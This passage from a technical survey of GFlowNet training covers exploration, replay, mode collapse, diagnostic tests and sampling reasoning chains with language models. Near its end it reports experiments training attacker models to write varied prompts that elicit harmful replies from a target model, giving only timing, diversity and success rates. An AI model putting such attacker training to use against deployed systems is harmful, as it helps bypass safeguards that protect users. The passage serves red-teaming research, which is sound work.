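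Off-policy trajectory balance had the highest correlation between log score and log probability on held-out molecules, and the least variation between runs. Its advantage was clearest at high β, where good molecules receive more of the target probability and are harder to find. Exploration made reverse KL worse, especially at low β, where the target is most diverse, probably because of noise from the importance weights. The correlation is a weaker test than comparison with an exact posterior, since a sampler that drew molecules in proportion to the square root of their score would also get a correlation of 1.

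They also tried a continuous problem, in which the sampler moves a point through ten small random steps to one of eight Gaussian clusters. Adding noise to the steps during training was essential for finding all the clusters.

Random exploration does not favour high scores, but it finds little in a large space. Suppose an explanation had 20 yes/no parts and the sampler had stopped producing one good combination. If 10% of each batch of 64 were drawn uniformly, that combination would appear about once in 160,000 batches. Tempering, which flattens the forward policy's probabilities, stays closer to what the sampler has learned. For example, taking the square roots of the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns a choice of 0.98 against 0.02 into 0.875 against 0.125. But a step that the sampler takes once in 10,000 attempts rises only to about once in 100, so tempering works best before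 a mode has nearly vanished.

Designers can choose better trajectories if they know something about the space. On the 128 × 128 grid, the modes lay far from the start, so Malkin and colleagues made the sampler less likely to stop and gradually removed this adjustment during training.

### The part of the gradient that avoids errors

Treating the training trajectories as fixed prevents a sampler from lowering its average loss by avoiding its errors instead of correcting them. Dall'Antonia and colleagues separate correction from avoidance in the full gradient. If L(τ) is the squared balance error and Q is the distribution that supplies the trajectories, then

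gradient of average loss = average of ∇L(τ) + average of L(τ) ∇log Q(τ).

The first term corrects errors. The second appears because Q depends on the network's parameters, and descent on it lowers the probability of trajectories with large errors. For the sampler that gives 00 a probability of 0.01, the first term contributes −0.09 to the gradient for the logit of 00 and the second contributes +0.20, so descent on their sum would make 00 even rarer. The second term outweighs the first when the balance error is larger than about 2, which corresponds to drawing an explanation about seven times too rarely.

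Standard training therefore leaves out the second term. The paper gives an example with only two explanations, one of which should have 95% of the probability. Training with the full gradient can stall when the sampler gives that explanation 25%. If Z′ stays at its best value, the explanation recovers when its probability is above 25%, but below that training drives its probability to zero.

Reversing the sign of the second term would make a separate sampler seek out errors for the main network to correct. But when one network serves as both, the reversed term can reinforce an explanation that is already too frequent.

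Dall'Antonia and colleagues give a case in which this happens. Suppose the first of two explanations should have a probability of 0.6% but has 25%. Its balance error is 3 and the other's is −1, so the average squared error is 3. Correction pushes the first explanation's probability down with a strength of 2 × 3 = 6, and the reversed term pushes it up with a strength of 9 − 3 = 6. The forces on the second explanation also cancel, so the sampler stops changing. If the sampler instead started with both explanations equally likely, the first explanation's probability would fall to 25% and stay there, provided Z′ adjusted quickly enough as the sampler changed.

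### Reinforcing only what is too rare

Negative Reinforce Dynamics avoids these wrong stopping points by applying the reversed term only to negative errors. At any stopping point, Z′ has stopped changing, so the average error is zero. If any error were nonzero, at least one would be positive. Correction would lower that trajectory's logit, and the reversed term would lower it further by raising others. That logit would still be changing, so this could not be a stopping point.

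The paper proves this both for on-policy training and for mixtures with a fixed exploratory distribution. It also compares the new method's speed with that of ordinary trajectory balance, using the gap between the largest and smallest values, across trajectories, of the logarithm of sampler probability divided by target probability. Whenever trajectory balance shrinks this gap, the new method shrinks it at least as fast from the same state. In families of distributions with one adjustable parameter, the new method also gets within any given distance of the target sooner, provided that Z′ adjusts immediately. Close to the target the two methods behave alike, because the extra term depends on the square of an error that is small there.

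These theorems use exact averages over all trajectories, so they do not cover batches that never contain 00. In the running example, when 00 has probability 0.01, the extra term strengthens the on-policy pull on it from 0.09 to 0.29. At probability 0.0001, the pull rises only from 0.0018 to 0.010, compared with 0.45 for plain trajectory balance with 10% uniform draws. The method makes better use of rare samples of 00 but does not ensure that they occur. The experiments mixed random steps into training, with probability 10% on most tasks and 30% for peptides.

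### Training a second sampler to explore

A separate sampler can search for errors without the feedback problem. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) trains a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to draw trajectories on which the main sampler, the student, has a large squared balance error. A large error often means that the student rarely or never visits a region. But it can also mean that the student draws a low-scoring explanation far too often, so the teacher's reward includes the original score as well. A mixing constant sets how strongly the teacher favours high scores.

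Dall'Antonia and colleagues compared their method with this teacher and two other designs. In ACE, the second sampler draws in proportion to score from regions where the main sampler puts too little probability. In SA-GFN, it receives a novelty bonus on top of the score. All three favour high scores to some extent, but training also pushes them away from regions the main sampler already covers.

On the peptide task, Negative Reinforce Dynamics found 11,637 promising sequences, ACE 2,674, the adaptive teacher 218, plain trajectory balance 111 and SA-GFN 81. ACE did better than Negative Reinforce Dynamics in one of the four runs. On the four tasks with known targets, Negative Reinforce Dynamics had a lower average error than ACE, the adaptive teacher and SA-GFN, though SA-GFN was close on a target with eight clusters.

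Some of this advantage comes from how the comparison counted updates. It included updates to both samplers, so the methods with a second sampler got half as many training iterations. On eight other tasks, every method had the same number of iterations and was judged by the average log score of the best 200 objects it found. ACE led on four of these tasks, plain trajectory balance on two, and the adaptive teacher and the new method on one each, though some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. A second sampler can therefore be worth the extra updates when the aim is to find high-scoring objects.

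### Replaying high scorers

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* favours high-scoring explanations because its samplers kept drawing too many poor ones. A fixed share of each replay batch comes from the best explanations found so far, and the rest comes from lower-scoring ones. The backward policy then generates a trajectory to each one, so the method needs to store only finished explanations.

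Replay cut the number of training rounds needed to reach the target's average score from 45,840 to 19,390 on a molecule-binding task and from 8,405 to 4,735 on a second molecule task. On a task of building collections of letters, it raised the number from 13,820 to 20,575. The samplers did not reach the target's average on either of two DNA-binding tasks. Replay raised the final score from 78.3% to 80.2% of that average on one and lowered it from 98.0% to 97.3% on the other. These figures do not show whether the samplers kept every mode, because a sampler can match the average while losing one.

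Training with a balance loss on high-scoring explanations does not necessarily make the sampler produce too many of them. Suppose the training data contain only 00 and 11, which each score 49. A sampler that gives every explanation a probability of 0.25 has zero loss on these data if Z′ is 196, because 196 × 0.25 = 49. Half of its draws are still 01 or 10. Maximum likelihood would instead teach the sampler to copy the biased data.

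Training on the sampler's own draws corrects its overproduction of 01 and 10, because it draws them often. Explanations that the sampler misses have to come from elsewhere. Someone who knows a good explanation can add it to the training data and use the backward policy to generate trajectories that lead to it. This would work for Bengio's proposal to supply theories that humans have already suggested.

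### Searching near earlier draws

Local search is meant to improve explanations a sampler has already produced. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) takes each sampled trajectory back several steps with the backward policy and completes it again with the forward policy. A filter determines whether the next round of search continues from the new version or the old one. All the new versions enter the training data, but training uses high-scoring ones more often.

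Other versions are more selective. *Flow of Reasoning* (2024), which trains language models to find varied solutions, searches only from the highest-scoring trajectory in each batch. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) keeps a rebuilt trajectory only if it scores higher than the original.

In the running example, going back one step from 11 keeps the first 1, so the search can reach only 10 or 11. To reach 00, it must go back to the start, which amounts to a fresh draw. If training keeps only improvements, a search from 10 can contribute 11, but a search from 11 contributes nothing. So the method adds examples of peaks near the sampler's existing draws, but an equally good peak far away may never appear. When Niu and colleagues added a local search to their method for Bayesian networks, the average score rose but variety fell, which fits this account.

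### Sequential Monte Carlo and weighted replay

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many explanations side by side and shifts effort between them as it goes. After a step from s to s′, it multiplies the weight of that partial explanation by

F(s′) P_B(s | s′) / (F(s) P_F(s′ | s)).

It then copies partial explanations with large weights and drops those with small ones. The logarithm of this factor is the negative of the detailed balance error, so if every step balances, the weights stay equal and no copying is needed.

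In the running example, the sampler chooses a first 0 with probability 0.02, but the correct probability is 0.5. With correct flows, a first 0 gets a weight of 50/(100 × 0.02) = 25 and a first 1 gets about 0.5. If one of 64 partial explanations begins with 0, copying turns it into about 28. But 27% of batches contain no first 0 to copy. Copying also doesn't help at this step if the estimated flow after a first 0 is too low, which tends to happen when the sampler has trained on its own draws.

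Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, train a sampler with trajectory balance on a mixture of its own draws and samples from sequential Monte Carlo. They also store earlier draws with importance weights, so that the weighted store approximates the target distribution. Training is therefore likely to reuse a stored explanation if earlier samplers drew it too rarely relative to its score, whereas score-weighted replay ignores how often they drew it.

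One of their tests has 40 Gaussian clusters in five dimensions. Its partition function Z is 1, so their bounds on log Z translate directly into the reverse and forward KL between trajectory distributions. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training trajectories | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Own draws | 5.19 | 3,157 |
| With uniform replay | 5.19 | 3,267 |
| With score-weighted replay | 5.18 | 2,413 |
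| With loss-weighted replay | 5.18 | 2,488 |
| With importance-weighted replay | 4.48 | 1,183 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | 10.56 | 30 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo and importance-weighted replay | 11.46 | 2.3 |

The sampler trained on its own draws missed most of the clusters, and replaying those draws uniformly gave it nothing new to learn from. With sequential Monte Carlo and weighted replay, the forward KL fell by a factor of more than 1,000 while the reverse KL doubled. The sampler now covered the clusters but put more probability between them. Every version used the trajectory balance loss, so the choice of trajectories alone moved the sampler from mode-seeking to mass-covering behaviour.

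Favoring high-scoring draws undid most of this gain. Choi and colleagues kept sequential Monte Carlo but weighted the stored draws by score instead of importance, and the forward KL rose from 2.3 to 3,038. Uniform replay did no better on average, with a forward KL of 5,063, and its results varied enormously between runs.

Sequential Monte Carlo alone does not reliably improve training. On a funnel-shaped target, adding it without replay raised the forward KL from 8 to 42. Training was unstable on some harder targets, and on a mixture of ten heavy-tailed clusters in 50 dimensions, importance-weighted replay alone made the fit worse. The main experiments used two rounds of off-policy training for each on-policy round. With five or more, results got worse and training sometimes became unstable.

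## Testing whether the sampler has lost explanations

Designers usually judge training by the average loss, but in the running example that loss fell while the sampler was losing 00. A small loss is evidence of an accurate sampler only if the training trajectories reach the explanations the sampler gets wrong.

### What a small loss proves

An October 2026 theorem in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* states this condition exactly. It bounds the symmetric KL, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL between the sampler and the target. For trajectory balance, the bound is

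forward KL + reverse KL ≤ D × √(C × average loss).

D, the total disagreement, is the sum of the absolute differences between each trajectory's actual and correct probability. It cannot exceed 2. C, the coverage factor, is the largest value, across all trajectories, of a trajectory's share of the disagreement divided by how frequently training visits it.

The proof starts from the log-ratio of a trajectory's actual probability to its correct one, which equals the trajectory's balance error plus the constant log(Z/Z′). The two KL divergences add up to the sum, over all trajectories, of this log-ratio times the difference between the two probabilities. These differences sum to zero, so the constant cancels, leaving a sum of balance errors weighted by the differences. The training loss weights each error by how often training visits that trajectory, and C accounts for the mismatch between the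 two sets of weights.

In the running example, half of the disagreement falls on 00 and half on 11. If 00 has probability 0.01 and the sampler trains on its own draws, C is 0.5/0.01 = 50.

| Sampler's probability of 00 | Average loss | C | Bound | Actual symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.215 | 50 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.018 | 5,000 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 500,000 | 68 | 6.8 |

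The bound rises because C grows faster than the loss shrinks. If training never visits 00, C is infinite and the bound is useless, even at a loss of zero. Broader training data make the loss more informative. When 10% of the draws are uniform, the sampler in the middle row has a loss of 2.1, more than 100 times the loss on its own draws, and the bound drops to 6.3.

Nobody can calculate D or C for a real problem, because both depend on the unknown target. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by making a stronger assumption. If no trajectory has a balance error larger than c in either direction, the total variation distance is at most 1 − exp(−2c), which is 0.18 for c = 0.1. For detailed balance, the exponent also includes the maximum trajectory length, so at 100 steps the same c guarantees almost nothing.

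A large loss can also accompany a nearly perfect sampler. Suppose there are a million equally good explanations, and the sampler gives one of them a thousandth of its correct probability. The total variation distance between the sampler and the correct distribution is about one in a million, but the squared error on that explanation is 48. A spike in the loss may therefore mean only that training has just found an underweighted explanation that holds little of the total probability.

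Since nobody can check every trajectory, Lei and colleagues derive a guarantee from two sets of trajectories, one generated by the sampler and one ending in draws from the target. If 1,000 of each all have errors below 0.05, the total variation distance is at most 0.11 with 95% confidence. Without target draws, they substitute a store of the best explanations found so far, and the guarantee covers only the proportions within that store. In the running example, a sampler that never produced 00 could pass the test perfectly with a store containing 01, 10 and 11.

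### When the gradient vanishes

Training can also stall at a loss above zero. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* separates the balance errors into a part that small parameter changes could reduce and a remainder they could not. The gradient depends only on the reducible part. The paper bounds the symmetric KL by D times the sum of a term proportional to the gradient and √C times the largest possible remainder. If every probability and flow has its own parameter, the remainder is zero. A vanishing gradient then implies an exact match, provided C is finite and the paper's regularity conditions hold.

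The sampler that chooses its two parts independently has a large remainder. When trained on uniform draws, it converges to a probability of 0.25 for each explanation, with errors of −1.95 on 00 and 11 and +1.95 on 01 and 10. Making the first part 1 more often would raise the probability of both 11, which is too rare, and 10, which is too frequent. Their effects on the loss cancel, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is 3.8.

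Large networks can have such blind spots too. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that build graphs with a standard graph neural network. The network can represent two possible new edges identically even though they lead to different graphs, and it must then give both the same probability. If the resulting graphs score 4 and 8, the sampler produces them equally often, however long it trains. Giving the network the graph that each edge would create as an input solved the problem in the paper's tests.

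### Scores, modes and correlations

Most evaluations look at the explanations a sampler produces. The next table shows common measures for three faulty samplers in the running example, assuming unlimited draws. The correlation is between log-probability and log-score, over the explanations the sampler can produce. The estimate of Z is the average of R(x)/q(x) over the sampler's draws.

| Sampler | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Average score, relative to target | Correlation | Effective sample size | Estimate of Z | Total variation distance |
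|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 missing | 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 98% | 1 | 1 | 51 | 0.49 |
| 00 nearly lost | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Too broad | 0.44, 0.06, 0.06, 0.44 | 90% | 1 | 0.91 | 100 | 0.11 |

The sampler closest to the target looks the worst by average score. Comparing the whole distribution of scores would not help, because the sampler that has nearly lost 00 scores 49 in 98% of draws, exactly as the target does. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* makes this comparison on problems small enough to enumerate, and acknowledges that it compares only scores.

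A common "accuracy" measure divides the sampler's average score by the target's and caps the result at 100%. The cap hides drift towards maximization, since a sampler that always returns 11 scores 100%. da Silva and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two GFlowNet variants, one using forward-looking flows. They trained both without requiring the flow into each finished explanation to equal its score. Such a sampler can reach zero loss while drawing x in proportion to R(x) times an arbitrary factor. Both variants had 100% accuracy on building sets and multisets. Ordinary trajectory balance matched the target much better but had accuracies of 94% and 81%.

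The faulty variants also found more high-scoring explanations, and their best 100 scored higher. da Silva and colleagues believe that some experiments in the papers that introduced these variants left out the same constraint. If so, the gains reported for forward-looking flows are weaker evidence of a better match than they first appeared to be.

Counts of modes found during training include any that the sampler later loses. Lei and colleagues counted modes among 268 million RNA sequences, both during training and in 100,000 draws from the final sampler:

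| Method | Modes found in training | Modes in final draws |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | 5,397 | 605 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 3,483 | 704 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 3,357 | 620 |
| Trajectory balance | 3,206 | 592 |

The adaptive teacher found far more modes during training than the others, but its final sampler was no better than one trained with subtrajectory balance. The drop from 5,397 modes to 605 does not by itself prove forgetting, because even a perfect sampler would produce only some of the 8,967 modes in 100,000 draws. The columns show only that the training count is a poor guide to the final sampler.

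The diversity of the best samples is even less sensitive. Suppose the best 100 molecules are split equally among four equally distant families. If one family disappears and the other three share its places, the average distance between molecules falls by only about 11%. If the sampler instead produces one family 50 times too rarely, a large enough batch may still contain enough of its members to fill its places in the best 100, and the diversity may not change at all.

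Correlation between log-probability and log-score tests individual explanations, but it ignores the slope, which is 1 for a faithful sampler. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* cites a slope of 0.58 for an early molecule experiment, so the sampler drew a molecule with 1,000 times the score only about 55 times as often. The correlation also depends on which explanations are tested. For the sampler that has nearly lost 00, it is 0.58 over all four explanations but 1 if the test set leaves out 00.

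If a problem is small enough to enumerate, one can avoid all these difficulties by calculating the divergence exactly. But training soon covers most of a small space, so a good result there is weak evidence that the sampler will do well in a large one.

### Unvisited and under-weighted modes

Effective sample size and the estimate of Z fail in opposite ways. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, explains why by dividing the missing target probability into unvisited mass, which belongs to modes the sampler never produces, and under-weighted mass, which is the shortfall in modes it produces too rarely.

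If a sampler matches the target exactly on some modes and never produces the rest, its importance weights are all equal and its effective sample size is 1, the maximum. In Xu's two-dimensional illustration, the sampler reproduces two of the target's six clusters and has an effective sample size of 1.00, although it misses 46% of the target mass. Networks trained with reverse KL came close to this idealized case, with effective sample sizes between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78% to 87% of the mass.

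The estimate of Z can reveal mass that the sampler never visits. If the sampler misses 00, the estimate is 51, and comparing this with an independent estimate of 100 shows that 49% of the target is missing. But if the sampler gives every mode some probability, the expected estimate is exactly Z, however wrong the proportions are. Xu built 12 samplers that visited every mode, some with as much as 64% of the mass in the wrong place. Comparing their estimates with an independent one from sequential Monte Carlo gave a missing mass of zero for all 12.

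In practice, the distinction between the two kinds depends on the number of draws. If the sampler produces 00 with a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 draws will almost certainly omit it and give an estimate of about 51, just as it would if the sampler never produced 00.

### The pre-flight check

Xu's check looks for both kinds of missing mass and needs no samples from the target. It relies on the idea that finding one point in a missed mode is easier than training a network to sample that mode. It has three steps:

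1. Search for modes. The program starts from many widely scattered points, climbs towards higher scores, and then uses the curvature to locate each peak precisely. Climbing without curvature often stopped at saddle points or left several points scattered around the same peak.
2. Estimate each mode's mass. The program fits a Gaussian with the height and curvature of each peak and calculates the total score under it. A peak twice as wide in one direction has twice the mass. Dividing by the sum over all the peaks found gives each mode's share of the target.
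3. Measure the sampler's coverage. The program assigns each of the sampler's draws to the nearest mode, with distances scaled by curvature, and calculates each mode's share of the draws.

The estimate of missing mass is the sum of the shortfalls at modes where the sampler's share is below the target's. In the six-cluster illustration, the search found all six modes and the estimate, 0.46, was correct.

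Xu then tested the check on three 16-dimensional problems with known answers. Using 2.7% as much compute as training the sampler, the check had an average error of 0.018 on a mixture of eight Gaussians and below 0.002 on two problems with 32 modes. The best results from sequential Monte Carlo took between 70% and 282% as much compute as training. They were far less accurate than the check on the 32-mode problems but slightly more accurate on the Gaussians. With 10.4% as much compute as training, the check's error on the Gaussians fell to 0.0001.

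The check also worked on samplers whose probabilities nobody can calculate, for which effective sample size can't be used. Xu trained the same type of sampler on the same target with two different gradient-clipping settings. With one setting, it reached only one of the 32 modes and missed 57% of the mass. With the other, it reached all 32, but 56% of the mass was in the wrong place. The check measured both shortfalls to within 0.006.

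Xu checks whether the search has found enough modes by comparing the results with those from a quarter as many starting points. Xu treats the estimate as reliable if the number of modes and their total mass have each grown by less than 10%, and if modes reached from only one starting point hold less than 5% of the mass. These thresholds were chosen by judgement. In 60 trials, 16 estimates met all the conditions, and 15 of them had errors below 0.01.

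The search and this test can both miss a mode that is hard to reach. If each starting point has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to it, 1,024 starting points will all miss it 36% of the time. Xu proves that no method can rule out missing mass with a finite number of evaluations, because a large mode could always lie far from every point examined.

A test on a physical system, a cluster of 13 atoms with around 1,500 stable arrangements, went badly. At low temperature, a single arrangement held all the probability, so there was no collapse to detect. At higher temperatures, where several arrangements mattered, a search from 500 starting points captured as little as 3% of the probability on average.

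The check does not apply to causal graphs, programs or written theories, because discrete explanations have no curvature. Parallel tempering is a possible substitute. It runs Markov chains on the target and on flattened versions of it, lets the chains exchange positions, and estimates each mode's mass from how often the chain on the original target visits it. In Xu's comparison, it matched the true missing mass to four decimal places but used about 16 times as much computation as the check. It needs only scores, so it could work on discrete explanations if the chains can cross between modes.

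### Comparing proportions in small subsets

da Silva and colleagues designed a test for discrete spaces, called flow consistency in subgraphs. It exploits the fact that a user can calculate how likely the sampler is to produce any given explanation, even one that it has never drawn. If only one route leads to x, its probability is the product of the step probabilities. If there are many routes, the user draws several backward walks from x and averages the forward probability of each divided by its backward probability.

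The test takes a small set of explanations and rescales the sampler's probabilities to add up to one within the set. It rescales the scores in the same way and measures the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions. Z cancels in the rescaling, so the test does not require computing it. The result is the average distance over many such sets.

The sampler that has nearly lost 00 should divide probability evenly within the set {00, 11}, but it divides it 0.01 to 0.99, a distance of 0.49. Within {01, 10}, the distance is zero. The average over all six pairs is 0.24, about half the true total variation distance of 0.48. Larger sets give a result closer to the true distance, and the set of all four explanations gives it exactly.

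da Silva and colleagues prove that the average is zero only if the sampler matches its target, provided that every set of the chosen size has some chance of selection. On tasks where they could also calculate the total variation distance, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. The test was up to 1,000 times faster. It also correctly identified the samplers with the arbitrary factor as worse than trajectory balance.

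Others have since adopted it. *Signal from Structure* (2026) used it to compare samplers of graphs and found that forward-looking flows performed poorly compared with the other samplers, even when the target was nearly uniform.

The guarantee weakens in large spaces. A bound on the total variation distance includes the largest error in the probability of any set, multiplied by the size of the space and divided by twice the size of the sets. For the 268 million RNA sequences and sets of 64, this multiplies the error by about two million, so the bound is useful only if the sampler is already extremely accurate on every set.

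The choice of sets matters more in practice. Da Silva and colleagues take them from batches of trajectories. In *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, da Silva Henrique and Mesquita specify an exploratory policy that mixes in random steps. If those batches do not contain 00, the test compares only 01, 10 and 11, where the distance is 0.02. Choosing sets uniformly would be no better in a large space, because nearly all of them would contain only poor explanations. The sets should therefore also include good explanations from other sources, such as human proposals, long MCMC runs or samplers trained from different random starts.

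### Finding the cause

Suppose a sampler keeps returning explanation A, and an outside source has supplied a plausible alternative, B. The following steps distinguish three possible causes: a target distribution concentrated on A, a mode-seeking objective, and poor coverage in training.

1. Compare the scores of A and B. Use exactly the score that training used, including any exponent, KL penalty or reference probability, and add up the scores within each family of similar explanations. If A scores 22,000 times as much as B, the target is concentrated and the sampler is right to return A nearly every time. Any remedy must then change the target. If the scores are similar, continue.

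2. Calculate the sampler's probabilities for A and B. If their ratio matches the ratio of the scores, the sampler has not lost B, and a larger batch should contain it. If B is much too rare, repeat the comparison on a set of other known explanations to see how widespread the problem is.

3. Search the training records for B and its close relatives. If they never appeared, poor coverage is the likely cause. If they appeared regularly throughout training and B is still too rare, suspect the objective or the network. If they appeared early and then vanished, the records cannot settle the question, because a sampler that trains on its own draws also removes B from its training data.

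4. Leave the objective unchanged, but fill about 10% of each batch with trajectories that lead to B. If B recovers and keeps its correct share after the extra trajectories stop, poor coverage was the cause. If B recovers but then fades again, the objective favours fewer modes when the sampler trains on its own draws. If B hardly recovers while the extra trajectories continue, the network may be unable to represent both explanations, or the optimizer may be failing.

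5. Train with a more mass-covering objective on the same trajectories. If B now survives, the original objective contributed to the loss. da Silva and colleagues saw such a contrast in their earlier work on divergences, early in training on a mixture of Gaussians. A strongly mode-seeking divergence concentrated the sampler on one region, while a strongly mass-covering one spread it over all the modes without separating them. A larger network or longer training should narrow the gap between objectives. If B is lost under every objective, return to the network and the optimizer.

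6. Build a version of the problem small enough to enumerate, and train on exact averages over all explanations, as Dymetman did with 27 sequences. This removes poor coverage as a possible cause. If the small sampler has lower entropy than its target, the objective, the network or the optimizer is at fault. If it matches its target but the full-size sampler does not, poor coverage becomes the leading suspect, although the network may simply be too small for the full problem.

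## Training language models to sample reasoning

A chain of reasoning written by a language model is also an explanation, and the space of possible chains is far larger than any grid or set of small causal graphs. Language models write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 chains of only 20 tokens.

### Reasoning as a posterior

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat reasoning as Bayesian inference. Edward Hu, the first author, is not the Hu of *Beyond Squared Error*. Given a question and its answer, they score a chain of reasoning by

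R(chain) = p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain),

where p is the probability under the original language model. The first factor is the prior, and the second is the likelihood. The partition function Z is the sum over all chains, which is the probability that the model reaches this answer at all.

Suppose the model can write only three reasoning chains for a question. It writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they lead to the known answer with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each chain gives scores of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to Z = 0.39. Dividing each score by Z gives posterior probabilities of 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23. The chain the model writes most often is the least likely under the posterior because it seldom leads to the answer.

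The score of any finished chain is easy to calculate, but sampling from the posterior is hard because the first token has to fit an answer that comes last. Hu and colleagues train a copy of the language model to sample from the posterior. If the answer is available at test time, as when filling a gap in a story, the copy can take it as input. Otherwise the copy gets only the question, and must learn from other questions what kind of chain leads to a correct answer.

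### One route to every string

A model that generates text from left to right can reach a given token sequence in only one way, so every backward probability is 1 and the trajectory balance condition simplifies to Z q(string) = R(string), where q is the sampler.

Trajectory balance did better than reverse KL on the 128 × 128 grid, most likely because the backward policy was learned. Text has no backward policy to learn, so any advantage of trajectory balance there has to come from less noise or from other training data.

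Many different strings can express the same idea. If one argument has 1,000 wordings and another has 10, and every wording earns the same reward, a target that depends only on the reward gives the first argument 99% of the probability. Including the language model's own probability in the score avoids this, because each argument is then weighted by the total probability of its wordings rather than by their number.

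### The first experiments

Hu and colleagues use the modified form of subtrajectory balance described earlier for causal graphs. The sampler may stop after any token, so the original model must score the answer after every partial chain. The loss sums the squared balance error over every pair of stopping points, with equal weights. The training chains come from the sampler, a tempered version of it, and a replay buffer.

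A toy task tests directly whether a model samples answers in proportion to their reward. The team asked GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the target, and GFlowNet training cut this to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to give valid numbers, but it still gave some far more often than others, because all valid numbers earned the same reward and spreading the answers evenly would not have increased the reward.

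The next tasks involved ordinary text, and one was to continue a passage with a sentence that is likely under the original model. Lowering the temperature for each token does not achieve this, because a likely first word may lead to an unlikely sentence. The GFlowNet was trained on the probability of the whole sentence, raised to a power above 1. At low temperatures, its best samples were more probable than those from diverse beam search, the leading alternative. With five times as much computation, beam search matched the GFlowNet in probability, but its sentences were less varied.

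In another task, the sampler wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the results 3.4 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting. The original stories scored 4.3.

Two tasks required reasoning. In the first, the model decided whether a sentence from a film review was objective or subjective, after writing a reason of at most five tokens. It sampled ten reasons for each sentence and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy and supervised fine-tuning reached 64.3%. With 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%.

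The second task was addition and subtraction with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, and covered problems with three or four numbers. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
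| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, buffer seeded with 50 solutions | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, no solutions in the buffer | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The last row shows that the comparison with PPO depends on the worked solutions in the replay buffer. Without them, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO, which learns from its own samples and has no such buffer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the sampler could not find good chains unaided. Seeding also mattered in the review task, where accuracy with 50 labelled examples fell from 87.7% to 77.0% without it. The off-policy loss made it possible to learn from the solutions, but most of the improvement came from the solutions themselves.

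### A sampler that did better than its target

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a faulty score, but their own examples contradict their claim that matching the whole distribution protects the GFlowNet from it. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO just repeated the expression, with a log score of −2.39, while the GFlowNet worked through the sum correctly, with a log score of −11.72. The useless repetition therefore scores about 11,000 times as high, and a sampler that matched the target would return it that much more often. Training also lowered the temperature of the target, which increases such a ratio.

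So the GFlowNet succeeded here because it had not matched its target. Most likely, the worked solutions kept it near good chains of reasoning. A longer or more thorough search might have led it to the repetition as well.

The accuracy figures also provide little evidence about whether the sampler draws chains in the right proportions, because the team ran the arithmetic test at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the model chooses its most probable token nearly every time.

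### Trajectory balance with many workers

Much of the time spent training a large model goes to generating answers, and on-policy methods can't update the model until those answers are ready. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) generates answers and updates the model at the same time. Several "searcher" processors generate answers with slightly outdated copies of the model and send them, with their rewards, to a shared store. One "trainer" processor uses the stored answers to update the model and sends new copies to the searchers every few steps.

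The score is the one from KL-regularized reinforcement learning, ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), where ref is the model before this training. Z is different for every question, so the team estimates it from K stored answers to the same question:

estimate of log Z = average of [log ref(x) − log q(x) + r(x)/β].

Each answer's balance error is then the gap between this average and its value of the bracket. The loss is the variance of the bracket across the K answers, which is zero when the answers are in the right proportions to one another. The maths and summarization experiments used K = 20.

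The trainer takes part of its data from the newest answers. For the rest, it either favours answers with high rewards or samples evenly from those with high and low rewards. Bartoldson and colleagues avoid relying on high-reward answers alone because that risks collapse.

The method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% in 82 minutes on four processors. VinePPO, the only method with comparable accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long. On a summarization task, the method matched PPO's win rate of 0.86 and kept the trained model about as close to the original. It trained about five times as fast as another method designed for asynchronous training.

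These results are strong for speed, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. That evidence comes from a third task, writing prompts that elicit harmful replies from a target model. Safety researchers want these prompts to be varied so that they can find many different weaknesses.

| Attacker and training | Time | Average distance between prompts | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one processor, not asynchronous | 11.9 hours | 0.65 | 96.6% |
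| GPT-2, asynchronous, 4 processors | 1.7 hours | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, asynchronous, 64 processors | 2.9 hours | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, one processor, not asynchronous | 37.4 hours | 0.32 | 100% |
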